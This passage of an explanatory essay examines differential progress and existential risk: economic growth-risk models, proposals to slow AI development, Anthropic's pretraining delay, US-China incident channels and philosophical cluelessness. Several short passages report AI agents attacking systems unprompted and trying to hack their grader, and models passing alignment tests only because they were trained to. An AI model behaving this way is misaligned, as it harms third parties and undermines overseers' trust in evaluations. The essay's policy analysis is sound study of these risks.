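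Since consumption C equals A times x, the hazard rate can also be written as k × Cᵇ ÷ Aᵇ⁻ᵃ. If b is larger than a, people can reduce the risk by holding their consumption constant and putting every later gain into safety. Otherwise, they can make the world steadily safer only by continually cutting their consumption until almost nothing is left.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner then ask what x people would choose. At the best x, the welfare from consuming slightly more equals the harm from the extra risk, and that harm depends on the hazard rate and the value of the future. If γ is above 1, the welfare from another 1 per cent of consumption shrinks as people get richer, while the value of the future levels off. The hazard rate therefore has to fall too, and it falls fast enough to leave humanity a chance of never destroying itself. If γ is 1 or less, catastrophe is certain to happen eventually,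 even under the best policy. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use a γ of 1.5, in line with common estimates.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner's illustration begins in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. The hazard rate reaches 0.1 per cent a year today and peaks in about 25 years, and the chance of surviving from now on is 65 per cent. Their formulas imply that after the peak the hazard rate eventually declines by only about 0.4 per cent a year, so it takes more than 170 years to halve, while growth in consumption slows from 2 per cent a year to 0.8 per cent. This decline also depends on people accepting ever stricter limits on what they do with technology, and Trammell and Aschenbrenner warn against reading their work as a case against regulation.

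When Trammell and Aschenbrenner add transition risk to state risk, the effect of speed becomes ambiguous. Without any change in policy, it depends on whether two risky experiments are more dangerous at the same time than one after the other. If they are equally dangerous, speed makes no difference. Policy can make moving faster the safer option when one protective measure covers many experiments. Monitoring wastewater for new germs works as well for twenty laboratories as for one, but each laboratory needs its own safety equipment. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their formula gives too much weight to shared measures like monitoring.

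In a revised version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may be high, though not necessarily unlimited. They explain, in a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), that there can be a best speed if transition risk rises more than proportionally with the rate of experiments. Suppose, for example, that at v times today's speed of progress, state risk adds 0.2/v to total exposure and transition risk adds 0.05v. Total exposure is then 0.25 at today's speed, 0.20 at twice that speed and 0.25 at four times, giving chances of disaster of about 22, 18 and 22 per cent.

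### What the models leave out

Trammell and Aschenbrenner themselves give an example in which faster growth makes catastrophe certain. They assume that protection improves over time regardless of technology, so that the hazard rate after t years is A ÷ (1 + t)², where A is the level of technology. If A grows as the square root of 1 + t, the hazard rate adds up to 2 over all time, and the chance of survival is about 14 per cent. If A grows as (1 + t)¹·⁵, the total has no limit and catastrophe is certain. The example is very close to Tomasik's worry that technology could advance faster than institutions and moral attitudes.

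Ben Snodin, who examined Aschenbrenner's original model in consultation with Trammell, thought it should shift people's views only a little. His main objection was that the hazard equation is supported by almost no data. The real risk depends on which technologies arrive first and how robust important institutions are. The exponents could also change. Mature AI might make safety work far more effective than it is today, or people might switch to goods that are less dangerous to produce, so even perfect measurements from the past could mislead. Snodin still accepted the narrower claim that richer people would want to spend more on preserving their future.

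The philosopher David Thorstad, whose paper Harris (2023) summarises, objected that the original model tied risk to consumption, even though the worst dangers may come from technology itself. The later model largely resolves this objection by having technology raise the risk directly.

It does not address an objection from Carl Shulman, who studies existential risk, that positing a single decision-maker acting for all humanity assumes away most of the problem. Such a decision-maker would have nobody to fight, so it would spend nothing on nuclear weapons. Real governments build dangerous things because they fear their rivals, and getting richer doesn't remove that fear. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) likewise finds that the danger from a race to build advanced AI depends on market structure and institutions as well as on technology.

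Another participant in that discussion thought short-sightedness was a bigger obstacle than rivalry. If Americans cared about foreigners as much as about themselves, they might pay ten times as much to reduce existential risk, but if they cared equally about all future generations, they would pay vastly more. Shulman replied that caring about the distant future can make conflicts worse. When only the United States had nuclear weapons, some scientists urged it to attack first, partly to prevent lasting totalitarianism. Shulman's argument is the stronger one where weapons are concerned. Wealth is more likely to reduce the risk of accidents and pollution, which nobody wants, than the risk of arms races, in which each side has a reason to spend its extra income on weapons.

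*The Paradox of Doom* (2025) also argues that a higher risk of extinction makes people less patient, and so less willing to invest in long-term projects, including those that would reduce the risk. If the risk is 0.1 per cent a year, there is a 95 per cent chance that somebody will be alive to benefit from a safety project finished in 50 years, but if the risk is 5 per cent a year, the chance is 8 per cent. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's calculation already includes this effect, since the value they give the future depends on the odds of reaching it. The effect therefore weakens the case for relying on wealth but doesn't overturn their result.

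### Growth and the risk from AI

Charles Jones, an economist whose work underlies most of these models, treats AI as a choice between growth and survival. Trammell and Aschenbrenner describe his 2024 model as essentially a game of Russian roulette. In the model, each advance makes people richer but carries a chance of killing everyone. Going faster doesn't change the total risk, so people have to decide when to stop.

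The answer depends heavily on γ. Suppose a year of life is worth four times a year's consumption, about what Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume for today, and AI would raise everyone's consumption a hundredfold and do nothing else. If γ is 1, people should accept up to a 54 per cent chance of extinction in exchange. If γ is 2, they should accept at most about 20 per cent, and no amount of further wealth would justify a higher risk. These limits are based only on the interests of the people taking the gamble. Anyone who also values future generations should accept much less risk.

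*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) values each death prevented at $10 million, so removing a 1 per cent chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person. That is more than a year's output per head even in the United States. The best amount to spend is smaller, because spending reduces the risk without removing it. The Australian Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026) reports that Jones's main estimate is above 8 per cent of GDP a year, even if people care only about themselves, and that some other assumptions give 1 per cent.

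Actual spending is far below that. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly a millionth of its output. They think this greatly understates the effort because it omits the cost of regulation and work that people do mainly for other reasons. Even if the true figure were a thousand times larger, it would be only a tenth of 1 per cent of world output. Growth has so far not produced the spending that the models predict from well-informed people.

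*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes how AI could prevent that spending. In one scenario, people hand control to an AI system whose values become fixed before anyone realises that growth itself is raising the risk of extinction. The yearly risk rises with the logarithm of consumption, so steady growth adds the same small amount to it each year, and extinction is eventually certain.

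Slowing down helps only if people use the time well. Gan models an AI company that faces a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure taken from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project. The company could first put all its computing power into safety research, then develop its models on the original schedule while using any spare computing power for safety. If safety research is just productive enough to keep this plan within its risk limit, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8 per cent, and customers lose 13 per cent of the value of five years' services. But nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the risk, so the benefit could be much smaller.

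People can also learn which dangers are real by waiting. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, distinguish learning by using a technology more widely from learning as time passes. Wider use can do irreversible harm, while waiting delays the benefits. They prove that when regulators don't know what a company is learning or wants, they get the best worst-case guarantee by capping how fast the company may expand the technology and revising the cap as evidence arrives.

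### Faster, or in a different direction?

The AI researcher Paul Christiano argues that the overall speed of progress matters far less than its direction. In his view, progress has made life better because people live better when they have better technology, but that gives no reason to expect faster progress to benefit the distant future. Growth can't continue forever, and once people have reached its limits, it will hardly matter to them whether that happened in 2900 or 3000. Christiano thinks that if the world of 1800 had suddenly become the world of 1900, the next century would have been a lot more fun, but in the long run the same things would have happened a hundred years sooner.

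Delay leaves humanity exposed to natural disasters for longer, but this adds very little risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite an estimate that natural causes have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance of wiping out humanity in any year, so a century's delay would add about 0.01 per cent at most. A reader of Christiano's argument was more worried about threats from outside, including hostile aliens. Christiano put the combined risk below 0.01 per cent a year, so a century's delay would add less than 1 per cent.

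The bigger disagreement is about state risk from human causes. Christiano thought that people could barely do permanent damage with existing technology. He thought almost all the danger lay in future inventions, and that faster progress would bring both those inventions and the means of coping with them sooner. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume this risk is already substantial. Yet in their illustration, advancing the whole world's technology by ten years raises the chance of survival by only 0.7 percentage points, while cutting the risk by a tenth in every future year raises it by about 3 points. Nobody knows which would take fewer resources, but the ten-year advance would be an enormous undertaking for a small gain.

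Ord (2024), in *On the value of advancing progress*, shows that the benefit of faster progress depends on how humanity ends. Suppose all progress comes a year sooner, and a year of human life as a whole is worth 1 unit today and 10 units at the end of history. If an asteroid ends everything on a fixed date, people skip a year worth 1 and gain a year worth 10, for a net gain of 9. If humanity dies from a technology it invents, that end also comes a year sooner, so people skip a year worth 1 and gain nothing. Ord thinks we can't be confident that faster progress is good, because we know too little about which kind of ending is more likely. He suggests learning more about how progress affects when humanity ends, or trying to advance some kinds of progress relative to others.

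The calculation leaves out the possibility that matters most to Trammell and Aschenbrenner: faster growth might get humanity through its dangerous period and prevent the catastrophe altogether. Another reply is that society may reasonably care less about the distant future. Ord objects that the case for progress would then amount to "robbing tomorrow to pay for today" (quoted in *Responses to Toby Ord's 'critique' of progress studies?*).

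In practice, nobody can speed up everything equally. Tomasik points out that any particular way of raising growth is likely to favour one of technology and wisdom over the other more than growth in general does. Removing tariffs between two rival powers and subsidising cheaper DNA synthesis might add the same amount to world output, but the tariff cut might make a war less likely, while the subsidy could make it easier to build a pathogen. A funder can therefore infer almost nothing about each one's effect on risk from how much it adds to growth.

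## What does differential progress recommend for AI?

Muehlhauser and Salamon advised that AI safety should progress faster than AI capability. Capability is what an AI system can do. Safety covers alignment, which means getting the system to do what its developers intend, and the ability to notice and stop it when it doesn't.

Safety research can be sped up, and the development of AI capabilities can be slowed, but either one alone may not be enough. Suppose safety researchers need six more years at their present speed, and dangerous AI is three years away. Making safety research 50 per cent faster would finish it in four years, which is a year too late. Slowing capability development by a third would put dangerous AI four and a half years away, but safety research would still take six. Doing both would finish the safety research six months before dangerous AI arrives.

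Donors can pay for faster safety research without anyone's permission. Slowing AI capabilities mostly requires rules, agreements between rivals, bodies that inspect companies, and professional norms among the people who build AI. Only the broad category covers these kinds of change. Companies may also need such pressure before they adopt existing safety methods.

The AI industry often fails to reduce risks for reasons other than lack of knowledge. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement warning that automated AI research might advance faster than anyone could understand or control. It says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, and asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of pacing the technology. The signatories understood the danger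 and worked for the companies creating it, but still thought they needed governments. The statement may strengthen a professional norm, but signing it took little commitment because it didn't ask anyone to stop working.

### Why rivals could both gain from slowing down

In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik hopes that developers with very different values would all gain from a slower race. For example, he expects hurried developers to leave out safeguards against creating simulated minds that suffer. Someone who cares most about liberty or national security would worry about other omissions but would also want the extra time.

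Suppose two developers each value a future shaped by their own AI at 10, one shaped by the rival's AI at 4, and a catastrophe at 0. If there is no catastrophe, each developer's AI is equally likely to shape the future. If they race, the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, and the expected value for each is 4.2. If both slow down, the chance of catastrophe falls to 10 per cent, and the expected value rises to 6.3. Both gain from slowing down, even if they agree only that they don't want a catastrophe.

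Tomasik's warning about selective caution applies when only one developer slows down. Suppose a careful developer and a careless one are equally likely to finish first, and their AIs have a 20 per cent and a 40 per cent chance, respectively, of causing a catastrophe. The overall risk is then 30 per cent. The careful developer can cut its AI's risk to 10 per cent by slowing down, but this makes it less likely to finish first. If its chance of finishing first drops to one in five, the overall risk rises to 34 per cent, whereas if it drops only to two in five, the overall risk falls to 28 per cent. With these numbers, slowing down alone reduces the overall risk as long as the careful developer keeps more than a one in three chance of finishing first.

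Tomasik left open the possibility that a country should slow down alone. He imagined the United States slowing its technology while China carried on. He thought it might be slightly worse for China to control the future, because China had a more authoritarian government and cared less about animal welfare. But he guessed that this mattered very little compared with the harm of faster technology everywhere. Most civilian technology crosses borders, and the United States tends to set the pace in military technology, so an American slowdown could slow other countries too.

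He last revised the essay in 2015. The argument works best when the leader is far ahead, but Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, says that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Such a leader might lose little by being cautious for a few months, but its rivals could overtake it if it stopped for two years.

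### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei announced a small unilateral slowdown on 30 November 2026. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the main passage of the announcement. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous amount of text. The company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

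Only Anthropic had to agree to this, which made it easy to adopt but limited what it could do. The next day, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimated the effect in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). The group's modelling suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic didn't stop its other research, so its staff could keep finding improvements to use once training began.

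A six-week delay gives the world almost no extra time, but it also gives a careless rival little chance to take the lead. Its value depends mostly on what Anthropic does with the time. Improving security seems especially worthwhile, because a careless developer that stole the model would get its abilities without doing the work. A reader of StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capability to alignment and safety. That is a direct example of differential progress, and it could matter more than the delay.

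Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for capability research. Amodei wants a law that would make every frontier company wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first. The purpose is to slow a feedback loop in which AI models help build better AI models. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, while Lifland looked at two earlier milestones.

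| Waiting period for each new model | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 3.5 to 5 months (for 60 to 90 days) | 126 days |

Gould and Bostock explain that the delays are short because researchers carry on with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Both sets of estimates use the AI Futures Project's modelling, so their rough agreement is not independent confirmation. Lifland stresses that his medians come from wide ranges.

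Amodei himself had hoped for much more. His September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He thought a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of the time, but they can learn a great deal from newer ones. He was alarmed by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems without being asked to, and tried to hack the program grading their performance.

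Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. He supposes that self-improvement would run through six more generations of Anthropic's models. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days, but the modelling implies a shorter delay because research continues during each wait.

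Amodei hopes other companies will copy Anthropic's precautions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. He says that once a few recruits have done this, those companies almost always take more interest in those practices. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz likes this mechanism but points out that a company has to build very powerful AI to have this influence, which encourages its rivals to build faster too.

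*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported slowing a later stage of training to improve safety. The other companies therefore did not simply carry on as before in 2026, which is some evidence against the worst case in Tomasik's warning. But the slowdowns followed a series of incidents in which AI systems misbehaved, so the companies may have been reacting to those incidents rather than to each other's example.

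Amodei and Lifland disagree most about how much time safety needs. Amodei thinks that careful choices can make the risk very small, and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks researchers need many more years to learn how to align superintelligent AI, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If China seemed determined to race anyway, American companies would resume their research, but go as slowly as they could without losing. This plan accounts for selective caution, but it requires American leaders to judge correctly when the talks have failed.

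### Limits that apply to every company

A common limit would let a company slow down without losing ground to the others that accept it. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed one that closely follows Muehlhauser and Salamon's recommendation. Developers would stay within limits based partly on perplexity until people's ability to understand and monitor AI reached a definite milestone. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so more capable models generally have lower scores. A model that typically gives the correct next word a one in ten chance has a perplexity of 10.

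Pachocki acknowledges that the measure is hard to compare across companies and misses improvements made after pretraining. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat, for instance by training a model never to use the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text badly but could still be extremely capable. Larsen and colleagues support the idea, but only as one part of a larger system.

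In December 2026, California legislators introduced a bill, SB 27, that would make two other limits binding. According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill would cap the share of their computing power that very large developers could use for frontier AI research and, for a set period, bar them from using a new model to automate this research. It would apply from April 2027 to companies that had spent more than $1 billion on such research in the past year and trained at least one large model. Lifland and colleagues strongly support the bill and have advised one of its sponsors.

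A law like this largely removes the disadvantage of being the one careful company in California, but it doesn't bind a developer in China. And under a cap on the share of computing power used for research, a company could still do twice as much research by doubling its total computing power.

### Talks between the United States and China

After Donald Trump met Xi Jinping in September 2026, their governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical announcements from both sides, except that the White House used Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". The similar wording shows that both governments accepted the arrangement, but the arrangement didn't require either government to restrict its own AI.

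The incident channel could still prevent a disaster. Suppose an American company loses control of its AI agents and they start attacking Chinese banks. Chinese officials might think the American government had ordered the attack and retaliate. American officials could use the channel to quickly explain what had happened and help Chinese officials block the agents. Both governments would have to use the channel promptly, even when the facts were embarrassing.

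A U.S.-China channel for warnings about AI incidents seems most likely to fail when the two governments have to decide what to report. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that it isn't clear which incidents would be serious enough to report or what each side would have to disclose. The channel could also backfire if a government that had ordered an attack used it to blame a runaway AI. After one such lie, the other side might not believe an honest warning.

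The talks haven't yet produced published limits on AI development. Trump said after meeting Xi again in Shenzhen in November that they had agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed, but he gave no details. Past treaties suggest that promises this vague change little unless somebody can check and enforce them. Still, keeping the channel open takes little effort, and officials who have dealt with each other over small incidents may find it easier to negotiate a slowdown.

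### Letting outsiders look

Rivals are unlikely to trust a company's promise to slow down unless outsiders can check it. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, has begun to do some of this checking. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), published in October, was METR's first assessment of the report. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July, its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions.

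The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do that much harm. They gave much less credit to its safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The protection that comes from weak models would disappear as capability improved, even if nothing else about the company changed.

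The review required Anthropic's agreement, and Anthropic kept the right to veto publication or remove any part. It did neither, but a company with more to hide might. Jurkovic and colleagues also had to rely entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic has since begun giving outside evaluators access similar to an employee's, and Amodei wants the law to require this of every frontier company. Such a law would prevent any company from refusing scrutiny that its rivals accept.

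Better access created another problem. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had given the reviewers extensive private data. But from a companion study, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could speed up other AI developers.

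That explanation is reasonable as well as convenient. Details of how Anthropic uses AI to accelerate its research would help the public judge the danger, but rivals could also use them to accelerate their own research. One solution is to show the details only to evaluators and government officials who can keep them secret, though everyone else then has to trust those people. METR did at least describe what kinds of evidence were missing.

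Evaluators also need to know what to measure. Cotra argues that talk of auditing is premature, because researchers have no settled way to tell whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. A model may do well on an alignment test only because it learned in training to do well on such tests. An outside review could then make people less cautious without making anything safer. For now, reviewers are probably more useful when they report incidents and explain their doubts than when they certify a model as safe.

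### Using AI to improve judgement and cooperation

AI may also help people build the institutions they need. *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), written by Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt and published by the research organisation Forethought, sets out this idea. Some of the tools it describes would improve understanding, for example by making forecasts or checking arguments. Others would help people negotiate and keep agreements, or would tackle a particular danger, perhaps by automating alignment research. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt think people can get these tools sooner by collecting suitable training data and building products that officials will use. When AI is advancing quickly, having a tool even a few months earlier could change which decisions it informs.

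One such tool could be a confidential AI negotiator. Suppose one government will limit its AI research only if the other accepts at least 10 inspections a year, and the other would accept up to 15. Neither reveals its limit, because the other would then insist on that number, so the talks may fail even though a deal is possible. If both told an AI negotiator their real limits, it could propose 12 and keep the limits secret. This would help only if both governments trusted that the software favoured neither side and leaked nothing. A government that had secretly tampered with it would learn the other's limit.

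Tools for collective judgement might do something similar for a whole population, by summarising millions of people's views and finding proposals that opposing groups could accept. They could also help a government find the most persuasive propaganda. Aird and Shovelain's benevolence threshold applies here because better judgement makes a malicious user more effective too.

Tomasik raised a related objection long before these tools existed. Carl Shulman had suggested improving public decisions with forecasting tournaments and prediction markets, in which people bet on future events. Tomasik replied that these would indirectly speed up technological development, and that militaries might use them in ways that accelerated arms races. Modern AI worsens the problem because a system that can forecast elections and plan negotiations can probably also predict which experiments will produce a stronger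 model.

A tool that helps everybody equally doesn't put safety ahead. Suppose again that safety is six years away and dangerous AI is three. A tool that made all research 20 per cent faster would bring safety in five years and dangerous AI in two and a half. Funders should therefore favour tools for work that AI companies have little reason to do, such as checking compliance with an agreement. General research assistants don't need charitable funding, because companies already have strong reasons to build them.

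In February 2026 Forethought applied the same principle to proposals for several countries to develop advanced AI together. It recommended designing such a project around differential AI development, so that members would tightly control the most dangerous work, such as automating AI research, but leave room for helpful uses such as forecasting and negotiation. Governments might find this easier to accept than a halt to all advanced AI, because they would keep many of the benefits.

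The same model can often do both kinds of work, so a project could instead restrict what people do with a model. The California bill takes this approach. During the waiting period, a company could serve a new model to customers or use it for safety and security, but couldn't use it to automate frontier research. An inspector would still have to tell safety work from frontier research. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and better at research. Someone outside the company might not even know the work was happening.

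## Why is it hard to know which developments reduce risk, and how can one act anyway?

To prioritize developments that reduce risk, people have to identify them first. In AI, the same research can make a model safer and more capable, and many other proposed developments are just as hard to classify. In his post for Convergence Analysis, Aird warned that people often can't tell in advance whether a technology will be more dangerous than beneficial, partly because later inventions can change how dangerous it is.

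People who know a subject well can disagree about whether a development reduces risk, even when each finds the answer obvious. Nielsen saw this with brain-computer interfaces, devices that connect a person's brain directly to a computer. Some people told him these were obviously protective because they might help humans keep up with AI. Others thought they were obviously dangerous, and Nielsen points out that companies or governments might use them to dominate people. He also wonders how much such opinions depend on which dangers people are discussing at the time. In 2002, when Bostrom wanted superintelligence to arrive before nanotechnology, more people worried publicly about nanotechnology than about superintelligence.

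### Why the sign is uncertain

It is hard to know which developments reduce risk partly because broad categories contain both good and bad ones. In his essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Tomasik favours social science over technology as a general rule, but stresses that both include plenty of exceptions. Social science, for example, includes research on how to keep a ceasefire and on how to write propaganda. Suppose 60 per cent of social science projects and 45 per cent of technology projects reduce risk, and the rest increase it. A donor who knew only the category and always chose social science would still fund a harmful project four times in ten.

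Timing and order matter too. Suppose a new laboratory method is needed first to make a dangerous germ and later to make the cure. Slowing work on the method looks wise before anyone has the germ, but afterwards it only delays the cure. Some people argue for developing a dangerous technology early, while it is still weak, so that others take the danger seriously in time. Tomasik finds a version of this argument in Steve Grand's defence of his attempts to build very simple conscious creatures in software. Tomasik and Bostrom are both sceptical of this reasoning because it can justify going slowly, to leave more time to think, or going quickly, to give people an early warning.

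A development can also lower one risk while raising another. In the 1980s President Reagan proposed a shield to protect the United States from long-range missiles. Many analysts objected that a country safe from retaliation would be more likely to attack first, and that the Soviet Union might do something rash in response. Suppose nuclear war has a 1 per cent chance in a given decade and would kill 100 million people. If a shield cut the deaths to 60 million but raised the chance of war to 2 per cent, expected deaths would rise from 1 million to 1.2 million.

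Whether a technology reduces risk depends heavily on who adopts it. Submarines that can retaliate after a nuclear attack may keep the peace if their owner only wants to deter others, but another government might use them to strike first. Even vaccines could help an attacker immunise its own soldiers before releasing a germ, and the Soviet Union hid its germ weapons programme behind civilian medicine. Nielsen still thinks vaccines are clearly protective on balance, which seems right, since far more people want protection from disease than want to spread it.

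Finally, catastrophes are too rare for people to learn from experience what prevents them. Engineers can compare thousands of car crashes with and without seat belts. But suppose a treaty either leaves the risk of nuclear war at 1 per cent a year or halves it, and both possibilities seem equally likely at first. The chance of fifty years without a nuclear war would be 61 per cent if the treaty did nothing and 78 per cent if it worked. After fifty years without one, an observer should be only 56 per cent confident that the treaty worked.

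Economic growth involves most of these problems at once, so it isn't surprising that economists still disagree about its sign.

### Disaster shelters and conflicting values

People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about whether a development is good. Tomasik, for example, would probably oppose disaster shelters, and he uses them to question his own view that education benefits people with very different values.

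Suppose 10 people support building shelters and 1 opposes it, and the number of shelters built is proportional to the difference, 9. Education then brings more people into the debate without changing anyone's values, so there are now 1,000 supporters and 100 opponents. Opponents are still one person in eleven, but the difference is now 900, so a hundred times as many shelters get built. In an election, which is decided by vote share, the same education would not have changed the result.

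Tomasik also imagines a Stone Age world where one tribe wants to leave nature untouched and another wants to develop the land. If nobody learns anything, the first tribe gets its way by default. Greater knowledge gives the second tribe the means to build, even if the first tribe learns just as much. But it might also help the tribes agree on modest development with nature reserves instead of going to war, so both could still gain. Tomasik hopes that such compromises are common and that cases like the shelters are exceptions, but he has no way of counting them.

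### Distant consequences

The uncertainties so far involve effects that someone can at least describe. Cluelessness is the more general problem that people may have no adequate basis for judging whether an act's total consequences are good or bad. The philosopher James Lenman raised it in 2000 as an objection to consequentialism, the view that the rightness of an act depends entirely on its consequences.

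MIT OpenCourseWare's *Notes on Lenman, "Consequentialism and Cluelessness"* (2009) summarizes Lenman's argument that many important acts, and a great many trivial ones, help determine which people will exist. Those people affect others, who affect others in turn, in ways nobody can trace, so the foreseeable consequences are "a drop in the ocean". Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, gives the example of Johann Kühberger, a church musician in Passau, Germany. Kühberger reportedly told a colleague that he had once saved another boy from drowning in the Danube, and that the boy was Adolf Hitler.

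Greaves (2016), in *Cluelessness*, explains why the effects of most acts don't fade. Someone who helps an old woman across the road slightly delays other people on their way home. A delay of a few seconds can change which child a couple conceives that night, and that child's whole life is then a consequence of the help.

We also can't count on the distant effects to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 later effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, their total will typically be about 80 units away from zero, which could easily outweigh the benefit to the old woman.

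Greaves accepts that nobody can be much more than 50 per cent sure which of two acts will turn out better. But she argues that people can still choose sensibly by comparing expected value, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which leaving her at the kerb does. The two stories deserve the same probability, so they cancel out when calculating expected value, even though the actual effects won't, and only the foreseeable benefit to the woman is left. Greaves calls such cases simple cluelessness and doesn't think they are a problem.

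Lenman rejected this kind of reasoning because it can lead to contradictions. If a stranger is about to take a book from a shelf, treating "red" and "not red" as equally likely gives red a probability of one half, but treating ten possible colours as equally likely gives it one tenth. Greaves replies that it must be sound in some restricted form, since people rely on it when they toss an unfamiliar coin or interpret a medical trial. She admits that nobody knows exactly what the restriction should be.

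### Arguments that don't cancel

Greaves worries more about cases where we have specific reasons to expect an act's indirect effects to be good, specific reasons to expect them to be bad, and no clear way to weigh the two. She calls this complex cluelessness. Her example is giving out bednets to prevent malaria. Saving children may increase the population, or parents may respond by having fewer children. A larger population may damage the environment, but Mogensen adds that it may also produce more inventions. Foreign charities might also make citizens less likely to demand health care from their own governments.

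These arguments aren't symmetrical, so we can't assume that they cancel out. The same is true of most disputes about differential progress. An arms treaty might restrain governments that want a weapon, but it might also make honest governments complacent. These effects work through different people and institutions, and there is no reason to expect them to be the same size. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would mean the problem affects more cases than she thinks.

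### When the probability is a range

Suppose a development will lower the risk of an existential catastrophe by one percentage point if it goes well and raise it by one point if it goes badly. If it has a 55% chance of going well, the expected reduction in risk is 0.55 × 1 − 0.45 × 1 = 0.1 percentage points, so on that basis it is worth doing.

Mogensen objects that evidence about such complicated effects often doesn't justify one exact probability. If it shows only that the probability is somewhere between 0.4 and 0.6, the expected value could be anywhere from −0.2 to +0.2 point. He thinks a rational person might then follow the maximality rule and prefer one act to another only if it has the higher expected value at every probability in the range. Doing nothing has a value of 0, which is between −0.2 and +0.2, so under this rule neither acting nor doing nothing is preferable.

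A lack of verdict differs from a tie, because adding a small guaranteed benefit to one of two exactly equal options would make it better. Here, adding a certain reduction of 0.05 point moves the range to between −0.15 and +0.25, which still includes zero, so there is still no verdict. The lack of a verdict also doesn't favor caution, because the rule permits a funder either to go ahead or to hold back.

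Mogensen applies the rule to a choice between funding bednets and funding the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on a special experience for a seriously ill child. He concludes that someone who cares only about the total good may have no reason to prefer the nets, although most effective altruists would consider the choice easy. If the future could contain enormous numbers of people, even a tiny change in the risk of extinction could outweigh the lives the nets save directly, and nobody knows whether the nets raise or lower that risk. Projects meant to improve the distant future have the same problem, since nobody can observe whether they work.

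He isn't certain of any of this. He can't prove that the range of reasonable probabilities is wide enough, and he is inclined to believe the usual recommendations of effective altruists even though he doesn't know how to defend them.

The maximality rule can also permit someone to turn down a guaranteed gain, a problem Mogensen takes from the philosopher Adam Elga. Suppose all anyone knows is that the chance of rain is between 10 and 90 per cent. One bet wins $15 if it stays dry and loses $10 if it rains, while another wins $15 if it rains and loses $10 if it stays dry. Taking both guarantees a profit of $5. But each bet on its own has a positive expected value at some probabilities and a negative one at others, so the rule permits someone to refuse both. A funder who judged projects one at a time could similarly turn down two that would be safe together.

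A different rule is to choose the option whose worst case is least bad. In the earlier example, that would mean rejecting the development, because its value might be as low as −0.2. Mogensen thinks rational people may be this pessimistic but don't have to be.

### Consequences nobody has thought of

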